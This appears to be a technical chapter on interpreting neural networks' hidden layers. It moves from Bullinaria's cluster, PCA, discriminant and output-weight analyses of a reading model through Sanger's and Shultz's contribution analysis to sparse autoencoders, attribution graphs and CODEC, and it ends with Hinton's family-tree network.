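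Bullinaria clustered 72 words containing the letter i, which is long in "pint" and short in "give". The tree grouped the words by the rule that a final e lengthens the vowel before it, so it only appeared to separate the two sounds. It misplaced the exceptions, which the network pronounces correctly. It put "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", and it put the whole family of "find", "kind" and "mind" on the short side. The exceptions still fell in the wrong clusters with 30 hidden units.

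Bullinaria points out that the network does not use Euclidean distance. Each output unit responds to one weighted sum of the hidden activations, so a small difference along the direction of its weights can change the pronunciation, while a large difference at right angles to that direction has no effect on that unit. "Give" and "gibe" share three of their four letters, so their hidden patterns are presumably similar in most respects. The tree groups words by this overall similarity, but the pronunciation depends on the one respect in which the two patterns differ.

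The distances between the 65 averages are also rather uniform, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and Bullinaria concludes that clustering "doesn't make much sense anyway". That seems slightly too harsh, since the tree of averages did separate vowels from consonants. But a squared distance over 300 units is a sum of 300 mostly small terms, and such sums tend to be similar, so small differences between them decide the tree's lower branches.

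#### What two components leave out

The first two principal components separated the averaged vowels, consonants and silent letters. For individual words, they produced the same errors as the tree, with "give" and the "find" family on the wrong side.

The first three components carry 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance over the full training data. Each share is far above the 0.33% that an even spread over 300 components would give, but the many other components together hold about three quarters of the variance, which a three-dimensional plot leaves out. With 30 hidden units the first three shares are 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6%, so the plot still leaves out more than 60%. As the four-input example shows, a component's share of the variance also doesn't measure how much the output depends on it.

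PCA still has a modest role in analysing modern language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current methods, recommends it for small-scale work and as a baseline. The survey notes that PCA's components must be at right angles even if the features a network uses overlap, and that PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts on recent benchmarks.

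### Multidimensional scaling

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) works from the distances between patterns. Bullinaria's version places the points on a plane and moves them step by step to make the order of their distances match the order in the full space as closely as possible. Only the order counts, so the plot may stretch or compress the distances themselves. The procedure can get stuck in an arrangement that no small move improves, so Bullinaria recommends starting from several arrangements and keeping the best result. Starting from the PCA plot guarantees a result at least as good as PCA's.

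For the 65 averages, the rank correlation between distances on the plane and distances in the full space was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first two principal components. Adding a third dimension raised the correlation only to 0.88. For a sample of individual words, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.83 for PCA. The exception words were still a problem, though they now tended to lie at the edges of clusters.

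The plots became less reliable as the number of words grew. The correlations weakened, and words that cluster analysis had shown to be close together often appeared apart. An MDS axis also has no formula in terms of the hidden units, so an analyst cannot compare it with the output weights or use it to place a new word. Both are possible with a principal component because it is a weighted sum of activations. The more basic problem is that the errors over "give" and "pint" come from relying on distances, and MDS improves on PCA by representing distances more faithfully.

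### Discriminant analysis and random groups

If the analyst already knows which distinction is of interest, it makes sense to look for it directly with discriminant analysis. This method takes patterns the analyst has sorted into groups and finds the direction that best separates them. Bullinaria used it on the long and short i.

The method splits the covariance matrix into two parts, S = W + B. The matrix W measures the spread of patterns around the mean of their own group, and B measures the spread of the group means around the overall mean:

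W = Σ_g Σ_(a in g) (h(a) − m_g)(h(a) − m_g)ᵀ

B = Σ_g n_g (m_g − m)(m_g − m)ᵀ

Here h(a) is the whole activation pattern for input a, m_g is the mean pattern of group g, n_g is the number of patterns in it, and m is the overall mean. For any direction v, the quantity to maximise is the share of the variance along v that lies between the groups:

R(v) = vᵀBv / vᵀSv

It is 0 if the group means coincide along v and 1 if each group collapses to a single point. The best direction is the eigenvector of S⁻¹B with the largest eigenvalue. For two groups, this direction is proportional to S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂).

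A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean a better description of the network. In the four-input example, suppose that A and C form one group and B and D the other. Hidden unit 2 alone then gives a ratio of 1, because its activation is 0.6 for A and C and 0.4 for B and D. The weighted sum that the output unit uses gives only 0.97, because hidden unit 1 also shifts the sum a little.

#### Separating groups that mean nothing

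Using 160 words, Bullinaria found a discriminant direction that separated the long and short i with a ratio of 1.0000. He got the same ratio when he assigned those words to two groups at random.

A direction in this space has 300 adjustable numbers, one per hidden unit, and placing 160 patterns at chosen positions along it imposes only 160 conditions. Unless the patterns are linearly dependent, some direction will satisfy all the conditions, however the patterns are grouped.

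Using all 511 relevant training patterns, he got a ratio of 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. The expected ratio for random groups is roughly the number of hidden units divided by one less than the number of patterns, here 300/510 or 0.59, so 0.61 is about what chance predicts. Although the real groups scored well above chance, the direction misclassified new words and made-up words that the network handled correctly.

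Bullinaria then generated 14,766 words and non-words by combining beginnings, vowel spellings and endings. The ratio for the real groups fell to 0.83, and the groups now overlapped, with 6,282 patterns in the range that the two sounds shared. Exceptions such as "give" and "pint" were again among the worst cases.

He attributes the failure to a difference between the goals of training and discriminant analysis. Training has to move each word to the correct side of the boundary, but does little to pack the words on each side closely together, because once an output unit is on the flat part of its sigmoid, even large differences in its summed input barely change its activation. Discriminant analysis penalises this harmless spread and may tilt the discriminant direction to reduce it.

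To correct this, Bullinaria started from the discriminant direction and repeatedly adjusted it using misclassified patterns. He added a small multiple of a pattern's activations to the direction if the pattern needed to move up the scale, and subtracted one if it needed to move down. The adjusted direction classified all 14,766 patterns correctly, with a ratio of 0.73. But most of the patterns near its boundary were not ones for which the network's output was borderline.

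The same procedure also separated randomly assigned groups, with a ratio of 0.49. An earlier account of the work, Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994), specifies that these were groups of training patterns. A flat boundary can nearly always separate random groups if there are clearly fewer patterns than twice the number of dimensions, and almost never if there are clearly more. That limit is about 600 here. The 511 training patterns fall below it, but the larger set of 14,766 patterns is far above it, so the success with random groups is only weak evidence against the direction fitted to the larger set. The poor match with borderline outputs is better evidence against it.

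In Bullinaria's network with 30 hidden units, the adjustment still separated the real groups but could no longer separate random ones. Extra hidden units give the analyst more directions to fit, whether or not the network uses those directions.

The random-group test closely resembles a modern control for probing classifiers, or probes, which are small models trained to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from hidden activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) also trained probes to predict a random label for each word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, while a probe with its own hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Barez and colleagues now include such control tasks among the standards probing studies should meet.

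### Output weight projections

Each output unit's incoming weights already define a direction, so there was no need to fit one for this network. A pattern's position along that direction, minus the threshold, is the unit's summed input sₖ. Because the sigmoid always rises, the patterns have the same order along this direction as their output activations. Splitting a hidden unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, changes the distances between patterns but not this projection.

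Bullinaria plotted the words with the long i projection on one axis and the short i projection on the other. Every word now lay on the correct side, including "give" and "pint". The words closest to the border were mostly exceptions such as "pint", words such as "hive" whose spelling pattern has more than one pronunciation, and "wind", which has two pronunciations itself. One would expect these words to be difficult. The ratio R along the diagonal between the two sounds was 0.72, lower than for either fitted direction.

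He also measured the angle between that diagonal and the fitted directions:

| | 300 hidden units | 30 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant direction: ratio R | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Discriminant direction: angle to the output weight direction | 113° | 24° |
| Adjusted direction: ratio R | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Adjusted direction: angle to the output weight direction | 63° | 3° |

Two directions chosen at random in 300 dimensions are nearly always within about 10° of a right angle, so an angle of 63° shows slight agreement. With 30 hidden units, the adjusted direction is almost the same as the one the network uses. The ratios are higher for the larger network even though its fitted directions are worse, so they could not have been used to judge how well the directions match.

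However, the angles may overstate the disagreement. A direction can point partly along dimensions in which the patterns never vary, which changes its angle but not the patterns' relative positions. In the four-input example, hidden unit 3 is constant, so dropping it from the output weight direction leaves all the differences between inputs unchanged, even though it turns the direction by 39°. A network with 270 spare hidden units may well have many dimensions with little variation.

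#### Learning and damage on the same plot

Bullinaria also used the projections to explain what happens when the network learns or is damaged. Before training, the weights are small, so every hidden activation is close to 0.5 and every word starts near the same point, ½ Σⱼ vₖⱼ − θₖ on the axis for output unit k. During training, the words move towards their correct regions. Rare words with ambiguous spellings enter their regions last and end up closest to the borders.

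Damage reverses much of this movement. When Bullinaria multiplied all weights and thresholds by a factor below 1, the hidden activations drifted back towards 0.5 and the words moved roughly in parallel towards their common starting point. Words near a border crossed it first, so the network began to mispronounce rare exception words while still reading regular words correctly. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make errors of this kind. A cluster tree that groups "pint" with "tint" could not have predicted which words would fail first, because it doesn't show how far each word is from the border.

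#### Where the projections stop working

An output weight projection agrees with the output by construction, so we learn nothing new about the network from the agreement. The projection shows how strongly the hidden layer as a whole favours each sound, but not which hidden units are responsible or how they came to respond as they do.

The method also depends on the output code. Bullinaria's network has a separate output unit for each phoneme in each set. The original NETtalk represented a phoneme as a pattern over articulatory features, so the network's output weights define a direction for voicing and another for tongue height, but none for the vowel of "pint". Bullinaria concedes that the projections would be much less simple with a code like NETtalk's.

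In recurrent networks, hidden activity affects later steps as well as the current output. While Elman's network processes "who boys" in the middle of a sentence, it has to retain whether the main subject is singular or plural for a verb that is still several words away. That information may have no effect on the current output through the output weights, even though it is necessary later. PCA revealed it because the method analyses all the variation in the hidden layer.

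In an ordinary feedforward network with several hidden layers, only the last hidden layer connects directly to the output. Researchers who study language models nevertheless apply the final output weights to earlier layers to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens. Barez and colleagues warn that earlier layers may organise information in a quite different format from the one the output weights were trained on. A later version, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer. Because each correction is trained to match the model's final prediction, it can hide the intermediate steps that the analyst wanted to see.

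## Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis splits an output weight projection into the parts that come from each hidden unit, where each part is the unit's activation multiplied by its output weight. Sanger introduced the method in 1989 to assign responsibilities to hidden units, and some current methods for analysing language models and image classifiers use the same product.

### Sanger's three-way array

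Sanger multiplied a hidden unit's activation by its outgoing weight and by a sign:

cₖⱼ(a) = vₖⱼ hⱼ(a) (2dₖ(a) − 1)

Here dₖ(a) is the desired activation (0 or 1) of output unit k for input a. The last factor is therefore +1 if the output unit should be on and −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution pushes the output unit towards its target, and a negative one away from it. Bullinaria instead uses the sign of the output unit's actual summed input, which gives the same result whenever the network's output is correct.

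Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk. Contributions are too numerous to examine directly (the original NETtalk would have 2,080 for each input), so Sanger cut the three-way array (output units by hidden units by inputs) into two-dimensional slices and ran PCA on each slice. Shultz and Elman explain that there are two ways to cut it:

- A slice for one output unit has a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. Its components show which hidden units work together on that output, and so how the network distributes responsibility for it.
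- A slice for one hidden unit has a row for each input and a column for each output unit. Its components show which outputs the unit helps or hinders at the same time, and so what that unit is responsible for.

Slices for single hidden units only make sense if the contributions include the sign. Without it, every column would be the same list of activations multiplied by a different weight, so one component would carry 100% of the variance and its loadings would be the unit's outgoing weights. With the sign, the columns differ by more than a scale factor because each output unit has its own targets.

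### Regrouping the four inputs

Leaving the sign out for now, the four-input example has these contributions:

| Input | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 | Sum minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.40 | 4 | 4 | −0.85 |
| C | 0.10 | 6 | 4 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | −1.2 |

The distance from A to C is now 0.35, while the distance from A to B is 2.0. Clustering therefore pairs A with C and B with D, which is how the output unit divides them. Clustering the activations paired A with B instead.

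The regrouping happens because the output unit adds up contributions with equal weight. A difference of 1 in any column changes the summed input by 1, whereas equal differences in activation can change it by very different amounts.

Contributions still depend on some arbitrary details of the network's wiring. Splitting a hidden unit into two identical copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, doubles the amount it adds to the squared distances between activation patterns but halves the amount it adds to the squared distances between contributions, because each difference in contribution becomes two differences half as large.

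### Connections that skip layers

Shultz and Elman adopted the method because analysing hidden activations could not fully describe their networks. They trained these networks with cascade-correlation, which starts with the inputs connected directly to the outputs and adds hidden units one at a time. At each step, it chooses the candidate unit whose activation correlates best with the network's remaining error. The new unit forms its own layer and receives connections from all the inputs and all the earlier hidden units.

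In a network where every input unit and hidden unit connects directly to the output, the direct connections from the inputs account for much of the output, but a table of hidden activations leaves them out. Shultz and Elman included the inputs in their analysis, since a contribution can come from any sending unit. They also replaced Sanger's slices with a single table that had a row for each training input and a column for each weight into an output unit.

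They then ran PCA on the correlations between the columns. They kept components with an eigenvalue of at least 1, except those that added little variance, and rotated the remaining components with varimax so that each contribution loads heavily on as few of them as possible.

#### Exclusive-or and arithmetic

In the exclusive-or task, the output should be on for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but off for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This task has so few inputs that it has little need for statistical analysis, so Shultz and Elman built a continuous version with 100 points spread over a square. The output should be on in two diagonally opposite quadrants and off in the other two. Two components separated the points into four clusters of 25, one for each quadrant. All three of their networks made the same distinctions, but the components and the roles of the hidden units differed between networks.

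In the arithmetic task, the network received two whole numbers from 0 to 9 and a third number for comparison. It had to classify the sum or the product of the first two as greater than, less than or equal to the third. Shultz and Elman trained three networks on addition, three on multiplication and three on both.

The addition networks produced two components. The first ordered the answers from "less than" through "equal" to "greater than", and the second separated "equal" from the other two. The hidden unit mainly detected equality. It did not have to add, because every unit already sums its inputs. In the multiplication networks, some hidden units also loaded on the component that separated "greater than" from "less than", as expected, because a weighted sum of two numbers cannot give their product.

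Contribution analysis of the networks trained on both operations gave three components, which accounted for 30.2%, 21.9% and 20.2% of the variance in one network. The components separated the answers and the two operations only in combination, so it was hard to assign a role to any single component.

#### Two spirals

The hardest task used two interlocking spirals of 97 points each, which wind three times around a common centre. The network had to tell which spiral a point belonged to. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other.

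The first two components picked out hourglass-shaped regions that covered parts of both spirals, and they treated each point and its mirror image alike. They did not separate the spirals, even though the networks had learned to do so. Shultz and Elman suspected that the sign term was the cause.

### Dropping the sign

In *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994) left out the target's sign and got more interesting results from PCA. Omitting it makes sense because the network uses the targets only to correct errors during training and has no access to them when it processes an input. Without the sign, however, the contributions no longer show whether a unit helped or hindered the right answer.

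In the four-input example, A and C should switch the output on, so their contributions stay as they are, while those of B and D change sign. Hidden unit 3 has the same activation for every input and so carries no information about the input, but its contributions are now 4, −4, 4 and −4. This variation comes entirely from the targets, yet the unit accounts for 39% of the total variance and correlates perfectly with hidden unit 2.

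Something like this seems to have happened in the multiplication networks. Shultz and Elman report that the bias unit was among the units that loaded on the first component. A bias unit has a constant activation, so its contribution to an output unit can vary only through the sign.

The sign term may also explain the result for the two spirals. If the contributions for a point and its mirror image are equal and opposite, reversing the sign for one spiral makes them identical, so contribution analysis cannot distinguish the spirals even if the network separates them clearly.

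### Keeping the weights in

Dropping the sign did not solve the spirals problem by itself. Shultz and colleagues found a second fault in the earlier analyses, which was the use of correlations. Calculating a correlation rescales each column to a standard deviation of 1. Each column of contributions to one output unit is a list of activations multiplied by a constant weight, so the rescaling cancels the size of the weight. The correlation matrix of these contributions is therefore the same as that of the activations, apart from possible changes of sign.

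In the four-input example, the variances of the contributions from units 1 and 2 (without dividing by the number of inputs) are 0.125 and 4, and their covariance is 0.1. The first principal component of the covariance matrix accounts for 97% of the variance and consists almost entirely of unit 2's contribution. It separates A and C from B and D by a wide margin.

The correlation between the two units is only 0.14. The correlation matrix therefore has a first component with 57% of the variance, on which both units have equal loadings. On that component A and D lie at 1.51 and −1.51, while B and C lie close together near the middle, at −0.11 and 0.11. The output unit's distinction has nearly disappeared. (Unit 3 has no variance, so its correlations are undefined and we have to leave it out.)

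Shultz and colleagues analysed the covariances of unsigned contributions for the same three problems and compared the results with the two earlier analyses. The percentages are shares of variance in one representative network for each problem.

| Problem | Signed contributions, correlations | Unsigned contributions, correlations | Unsigned contributions, covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous exclusive-or | Four clusters, but no component has a clear role | Components 1 and 2 follow x and y; component 3 separates the outputs | Component 1 separates the outputs (44.3%); components 2 and 3 follow x and y (26.1% and 25.6%) |
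| Addition and multiplication | Answers and operations separate only through combinations of components | The largest components follow the input numbers; smaller ones share the answers and operations | Component 1 orders the answers (51.1%); component 2 separates the operations (20.2%); components 3 and 4 follow the two numbers (10.6% and 7.0%) |
| Two spirals | Mirror symmetry, no separation | Mirror symmetry, no separation | Components 2 and 4 together separate most of the points (20.7% and 9.8%) |

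The covariance results are much easier to read, and they were similar across the three networks for each problem, even though the networks' weights differed.

Shultz and colleagues call the covariance results "more valid" because they show the distinctions that the networks had to learn. This is a slightly odd test for a network with one output unit, because the contributions add up to the unit's summed input, apart from any bias the analyst leaves out. If the network classifies all 194 spiral points correctly, the sum of the contributions therefore separates them perfectly without PCA, whereas components 2 and 4 misplaced 22 of them.

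The largest component in the spirals network accounted for 40.7% of the variance and followed the x coordinate. The x coordinate alone does not show which spiral a point belongs to, so much of this variation presumably cancels out before it reaches the output.

### How many inputs depend on one unit

The size of a contribution can also show how vulnerable a network is to damage. Bullinaria describes a measure that he and Chater used in 1995 in work on connectionist models of brain damage. They divided each contribution by the output unit's total summed input, including the threshold:

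C = vₖⱼ hⱼ / sₖ

If C is greater than 1, removing the contribution reverses the sign of the total, and the output unit switches from on to off or the other way round. In the four-input example, the total for A is 1.2 and hidden unit 2 contributes 6, so C is 5. Without that contribution the total would be −4.8.

Bullinaria and Chater counted how many of a simple model's inputs had at least one contribution with C above 1. In networks with the minimum number of hidden units, every input did. The share fell as the hidden layer grew and reached zero above about 150 hidden units, where no input depended on any single connection from the hidden layer to the output.

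Smaller ratios matter if the damage is more extensive. For example, when several contributions each have a C above 1/3, losing three of them may reverse the output. Bullinaria and Chater therefore also counted inputs with contributions above 0.5 and 0.3, and these numbers fell more slowly. Bullinaria found it worrying that a reasonably robust network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

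When researchers simulate brain damage in a small network, removing one unit can make the network fail on a particular group of words. A larger network trained on the same task might show no such effect, so the failure may not be a good model of a selective deficit in a patient. In a large network, an analyst can learn little from the contribution of any one hidden unit and has to look for groups of units that work together.

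### From units to learned features

Work on language models uses contributions in almost their original form. Most of these models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The final weights convert this total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply one component's addition to it by the output weights for a given token to get that component's direct contribution to the token's logit. The result is approximate only because the model also normalises the stream, so the researcher has to hold the normalising factor fixed.

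A component's direct contribution leaves out its effect on later layers, which may be the main way it matters. Individual units are also often poor building blocks for the analysis, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has units and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

#### Sparse autoencoders

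Researchers address the second problem with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation pattern h and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies the technique to networks that solve physics equations, gives the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one learned feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. The columns have length 1, so that a larger entry in z always means more of that direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error together with a penalty on active features, typically

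‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. Without it, the network could minimise the penalty by setting every feature to zero. The second term keeps most features at zero for any given input. *PhysSAE* uses 512 features for a layer of 128 units. With fewer features than units, the autoencoder would have to compress the patterns, so each feature would mix several things.

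Unlike principal components, these directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than there are units. But an autoencoder trained on activations, like PCA, learns whatever helps to reconstruct them, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

#### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined learned features with contribution analysis to follow a language model's computation through all its layers. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

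Ameisen and colleagues take their features from a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, and it replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that contain ordinary hidden units. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features. They tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When it replaced the MLPs, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in about half of these cases.

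To analyse one prompt, they add back the reconstruction errors and freeze two other sources of nonlinearity at the values they took on that prompt. These are the normalising factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. The altered model now gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the summed input of each feature is a linear function of earlier features. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

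A(s → t) = a_s w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the sending feature and w(s → t) is the total weight along all the direct paths between the two. This is the contribution again, without the sign, and it now applies to every step and not only to the last one. The contributions into a feature add up to its summed input. Together they form an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the logits.

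In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote the first letter of each word, and end at features that promote "DAG".

A full graph may have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A graph can match the output exactly without showing the original model's mechanism, so the researchers also change features in the original model and check whether later features respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

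Freezing the attention patterns leaves a more serious gap. A graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. "National" has almost no influence in the example graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by affecting the attention patterns. The gap affects nearly everything in the graph, because transcoders read and write only at one position in the text. Any interaction between features at different positions has to go through attention, as noted in a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

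Anthropic released tools for drawing these graphs in May 2025, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Goodfire's outside replication, *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, supports the method's ability to find interesting structure but also hints that different sparse models may break a computation down differently.

### Decomposing contributions directly

Ameisen and colleagues find features first and then calculate their contributions. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes CODEC, a method that calculates the contributions of the hidden units first and then trains a sparse autoencoder on those contributions. The directions it finds, called modes, are groups of units that tend to drive the output together.

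Melander and colleagues start with the problem that led Sanger to use slices. An image classifier with 1,000 classes would give each hidden unit 1,000 contributions per image. They avoid a third dimension for classes by explaining a single number for each image, normally the logit of the class that the network ranks highest.

#### Contributions in a deep network

A hidden unit in the middle of a deep network has no single outgoing weight to the output, so CODEC has to use a substitute. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the output y changes when the hidden activation changes slightly:

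cⱼ = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

In a linear network the gradient is a constant weight, and the formula gives the exact contribution. In a nonlinear network the gradient depends on the input. In the four-input example, the output activation for A is 0.77, where the slope of the logistic curve is 0.178. The formula gives contributions of 0.08, 1.07 and 0.71 for the three hidden units. These add up to 1.86, more than twice the activation they should explain. If an input put the output unit on the flat part of the curve, the formula would give contributions close to zero, even if the hidden units had driven the output there.

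CODEC therefore uses integrated gradients. This method moves gradually from a baseline, such as a blank input, to the real input and adds up the effects of each small change along the way:

cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂α) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The contributions now add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. For A, with all hidden activations rising in proportion from zero, the contributions are 0.03, 0.44 and 0.29, which sum to 0.77 when added before rounding. Melander and colleagues approximate the integral in ten steps.

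#### What CODEC found in image classifiers

They applied CODEC to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The hidden units of such a network form channels, each of which looks for the same feature at every position in the image. Melander and colleagues added up the contributions over all positions to get one value per channel. The autoencoder had three times as many modes as channels, and it reproduced the contributions about as well as a similar autoencoder reproduced the activations. (On average it explained 85% of the variance, against 84% for activations.)

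At every layer, fewer channels contributed substantially to an image's classification than were substantially active. The contributions also became more concentrated in the later layers. However, it took more principal components to describe the average contributions for the different classes than to describe the average activations. The network seems to use a small set of channels for each image, but different sets for different classes.

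The contribution modes matched the image classes better than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of target, because CODEC measures contributions to the logit of the predicted class. If the network classifies two photographs as pandas, their contributions both depend on the weights that lead to the panda logit, even if their activations differ. This adds information about the predicted class, much as Sanger's sign adds information about the target.

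Removing channels from the network is a fairer test. Melander and colleagues found the modes that best matched the class "black widow" and removed the 2% of channels most prominent in the top two. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. When they kept only the prominent channels, the network could classify little except black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did, and with fewer channels removed.

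In ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images, activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did. Yet in the deeper half of the network, removing the channels in a class's activation mode harmed performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some channels represent a class while suppressing it. Someone looking only at activations would label such a channel "panda" without seeing that it makes the answer "panda" less likely. Contribution modes did better in the removal test, though the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50.

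Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to a network that predicts how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. Its hidden units correlate well with recordings from interneurons, the cells that pass signals within the retina. The visual pattern that drove an output cell changed from moment to moment, depending on which modes were active together. This result gives neuroscientists specific combinations of cells to test.

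The modes were stable when Melander and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from other random starting points, but they compared the modes after adding together all those associated with a class, so individual modes may be less stable. For language models, they have so far only measured how long it takes to calculate the contributions, and have not trained autoencoders on those contributions.

### Baselines and cancellation

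Every contribution is relative to a baseline. Sanger's product uses zero, which is partly arbitrary because we can swap a hidden unit's "on" and "off" states without changing the network's output. If we recode hidden unit 2 this way, its contribution to A and C changes from 6 to −4, and its contribution to B and D changes from 4 to −6. The output unit's threshold falls by 10 to compensate.

The inputs that depend on the unit, as measured by Bullinaria and Chater's ratio, then differ between the two networks. Setting unit 2 to zero switches A and C off in the original network and leaves B and D unchanged, but in the recoded network it switches B and D on and leaves A and C unchanged.

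One alternative is to measure each activation from its average:

cₖⱼ = vₖⱼ (hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)

With either coding, unit 2 now contributes 1 to A and C and −1 to B and D, and the constant unit 3 contributes nothing. Fixing unit 2 at its average reverses the output for B and C, whose totals were closest to zero. This baseline suits questions about differences between inputs, but it is less suitable for predicting the effect of a dead unit, because such a unit sends zero rather than its average.

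Large contributions can also cancel. Suppose we add two hidden units to the example that both copy hidden unit 1, with outgoing weights of 10 and −10. Their contributions are 9 and −9 for A, 8 and −8 for B, 2 and −2 for C, and 1 and −1 for D. Together they never affect the output, but they dominate the distances. A is now 2.4 from B and 9.9 from C, so clustering the contributions pairs A with B, as clustering the activations did. PCA would likewise give its first component to these two units.

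Adding contributions together before the analysis has the opposite drawback, because strong positive and negative contributions can cancel out. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that a channel's positive contributions in some parts of the image closely matched its negative contributions in others, so a single net value for the channel would be close to zero. They therefore separated the positive and negative parts, but used only the positive ones to find modes, so the modes show which channels promote a class but not which suppress it.

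## Reading the pattern of weights

Contributions combine weights with activations, but an analyst can also read the weights alone. A hidden unit's incoming weights show what it detects, and its outgoing weights show what it promotes or suppresses. This method works very well on some small networks but can be badly misleading, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour.

### Incoming and outgoing weights

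If input activities run from 0 to 1, a hidden unit responds most strongly when every input with a positive weight is on and every input with a negative weight is off. The signs of the incoming weights therefore form a template of the input that most activates the unit. Outgoing weights are simpler to read. A hidden unit pushes an output unit's activity up through a large positive weight and down through a large negative one.

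The input that activates a unit most strongly can be a poor guide to what the unit does. In the mirror-symmetry network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained, one hidden unit has incoming weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The row 1 0 1 0 1 0 gives it the largest sum, 25.0, but the unit comes on for 28 of the 64 possible rows, half of all the asymmetrical ones, so it would be misleading to call it a detector of alternating rows. The other hidden unit has the opposite template and comes on for the other 28 asymmetrical rows. Both units have outgoing weights that suppress the output, which suggests that they do the same job despite their opposite templates.

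Long lists of weights are hard to read, so researchers often draw them as Hinton diagrams. Each weight is a rectangle, white if positive and black if negative, with an area proportional to the size of the weight. A weight four times as large as another therefore looks only twice as wide. The rectangles for one unit form a block, arranged in the same layout as the unit's inputs.

### The family-tree network

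The best-known diagram of this kind comes from a network that learned the relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each family has 12 people, and the two trees have the same shape. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, writes the facts as triples of a person, a relationship and a second person. There are 12 relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece, and 104 triples in all. The network receives the first two terms of a triple and has to produce the third. When there is more than one answer (Colin has two aunts, for example), the network has to turn on the output units for all of them.

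Each person has a separate input unit and a separate output unit, and each relationship has its own input unit. Hinton calls this coding neutral because it makes all pairs of people equally similar. The coding does not show that Colin is English or belongs to the youngest generation.

The network has five layers:

1. 24 input units for the first person and 12 for the relationship
2. six hidden units that receive only the person, and six that receive only the relationship
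3. 12 central hidden units, which receive all 12 units of the second layer
4. six more hidden units
5. 24 output units for the second person

This makes 576 weights, not counting biases. Everything the network uses about the first person has to pass through the six hidden units in the second layer. Hinton explains that this bottleneck forces the network to represent people by distributed patterns. Six units are not many, since it would take at least five to give 24 people different patterns if each unit could only be on or off.

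Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the triples for 1,500 sweeps, and it then completed the remaining four correctly. Four is a small test, but each triple had 24 possible answers, so the network is unlikely to have got them all right by luck.

#### What the six units encode

The diagram shows the 144 weights from the people to these six units. In each unit's block, the English people are in the top row, and each Italian is directly below their English counterpart. The two rows should therefore have opposite colours if the unit distinguishes nationality, and match if it doesn't.

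Unit 1 mainly encodes nationality. Most of the other units don't, so an English person and their Italian counterpart have similar activation patterns, and what the network learns about one family tree carries over to the other. Unit 2 encodes generation. Another unit encodes the person's branch of the family. It is unit 6 in the account by Rumelhart and colleagues and unit 4 in Hinton's later survey, but the numbering is arbitrary.

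Hinton's survey adds that unit 2 uses three values for the generations. A weight close to zero may therefore be one of those values, and does not necessarily mean that the unit ignores that person.

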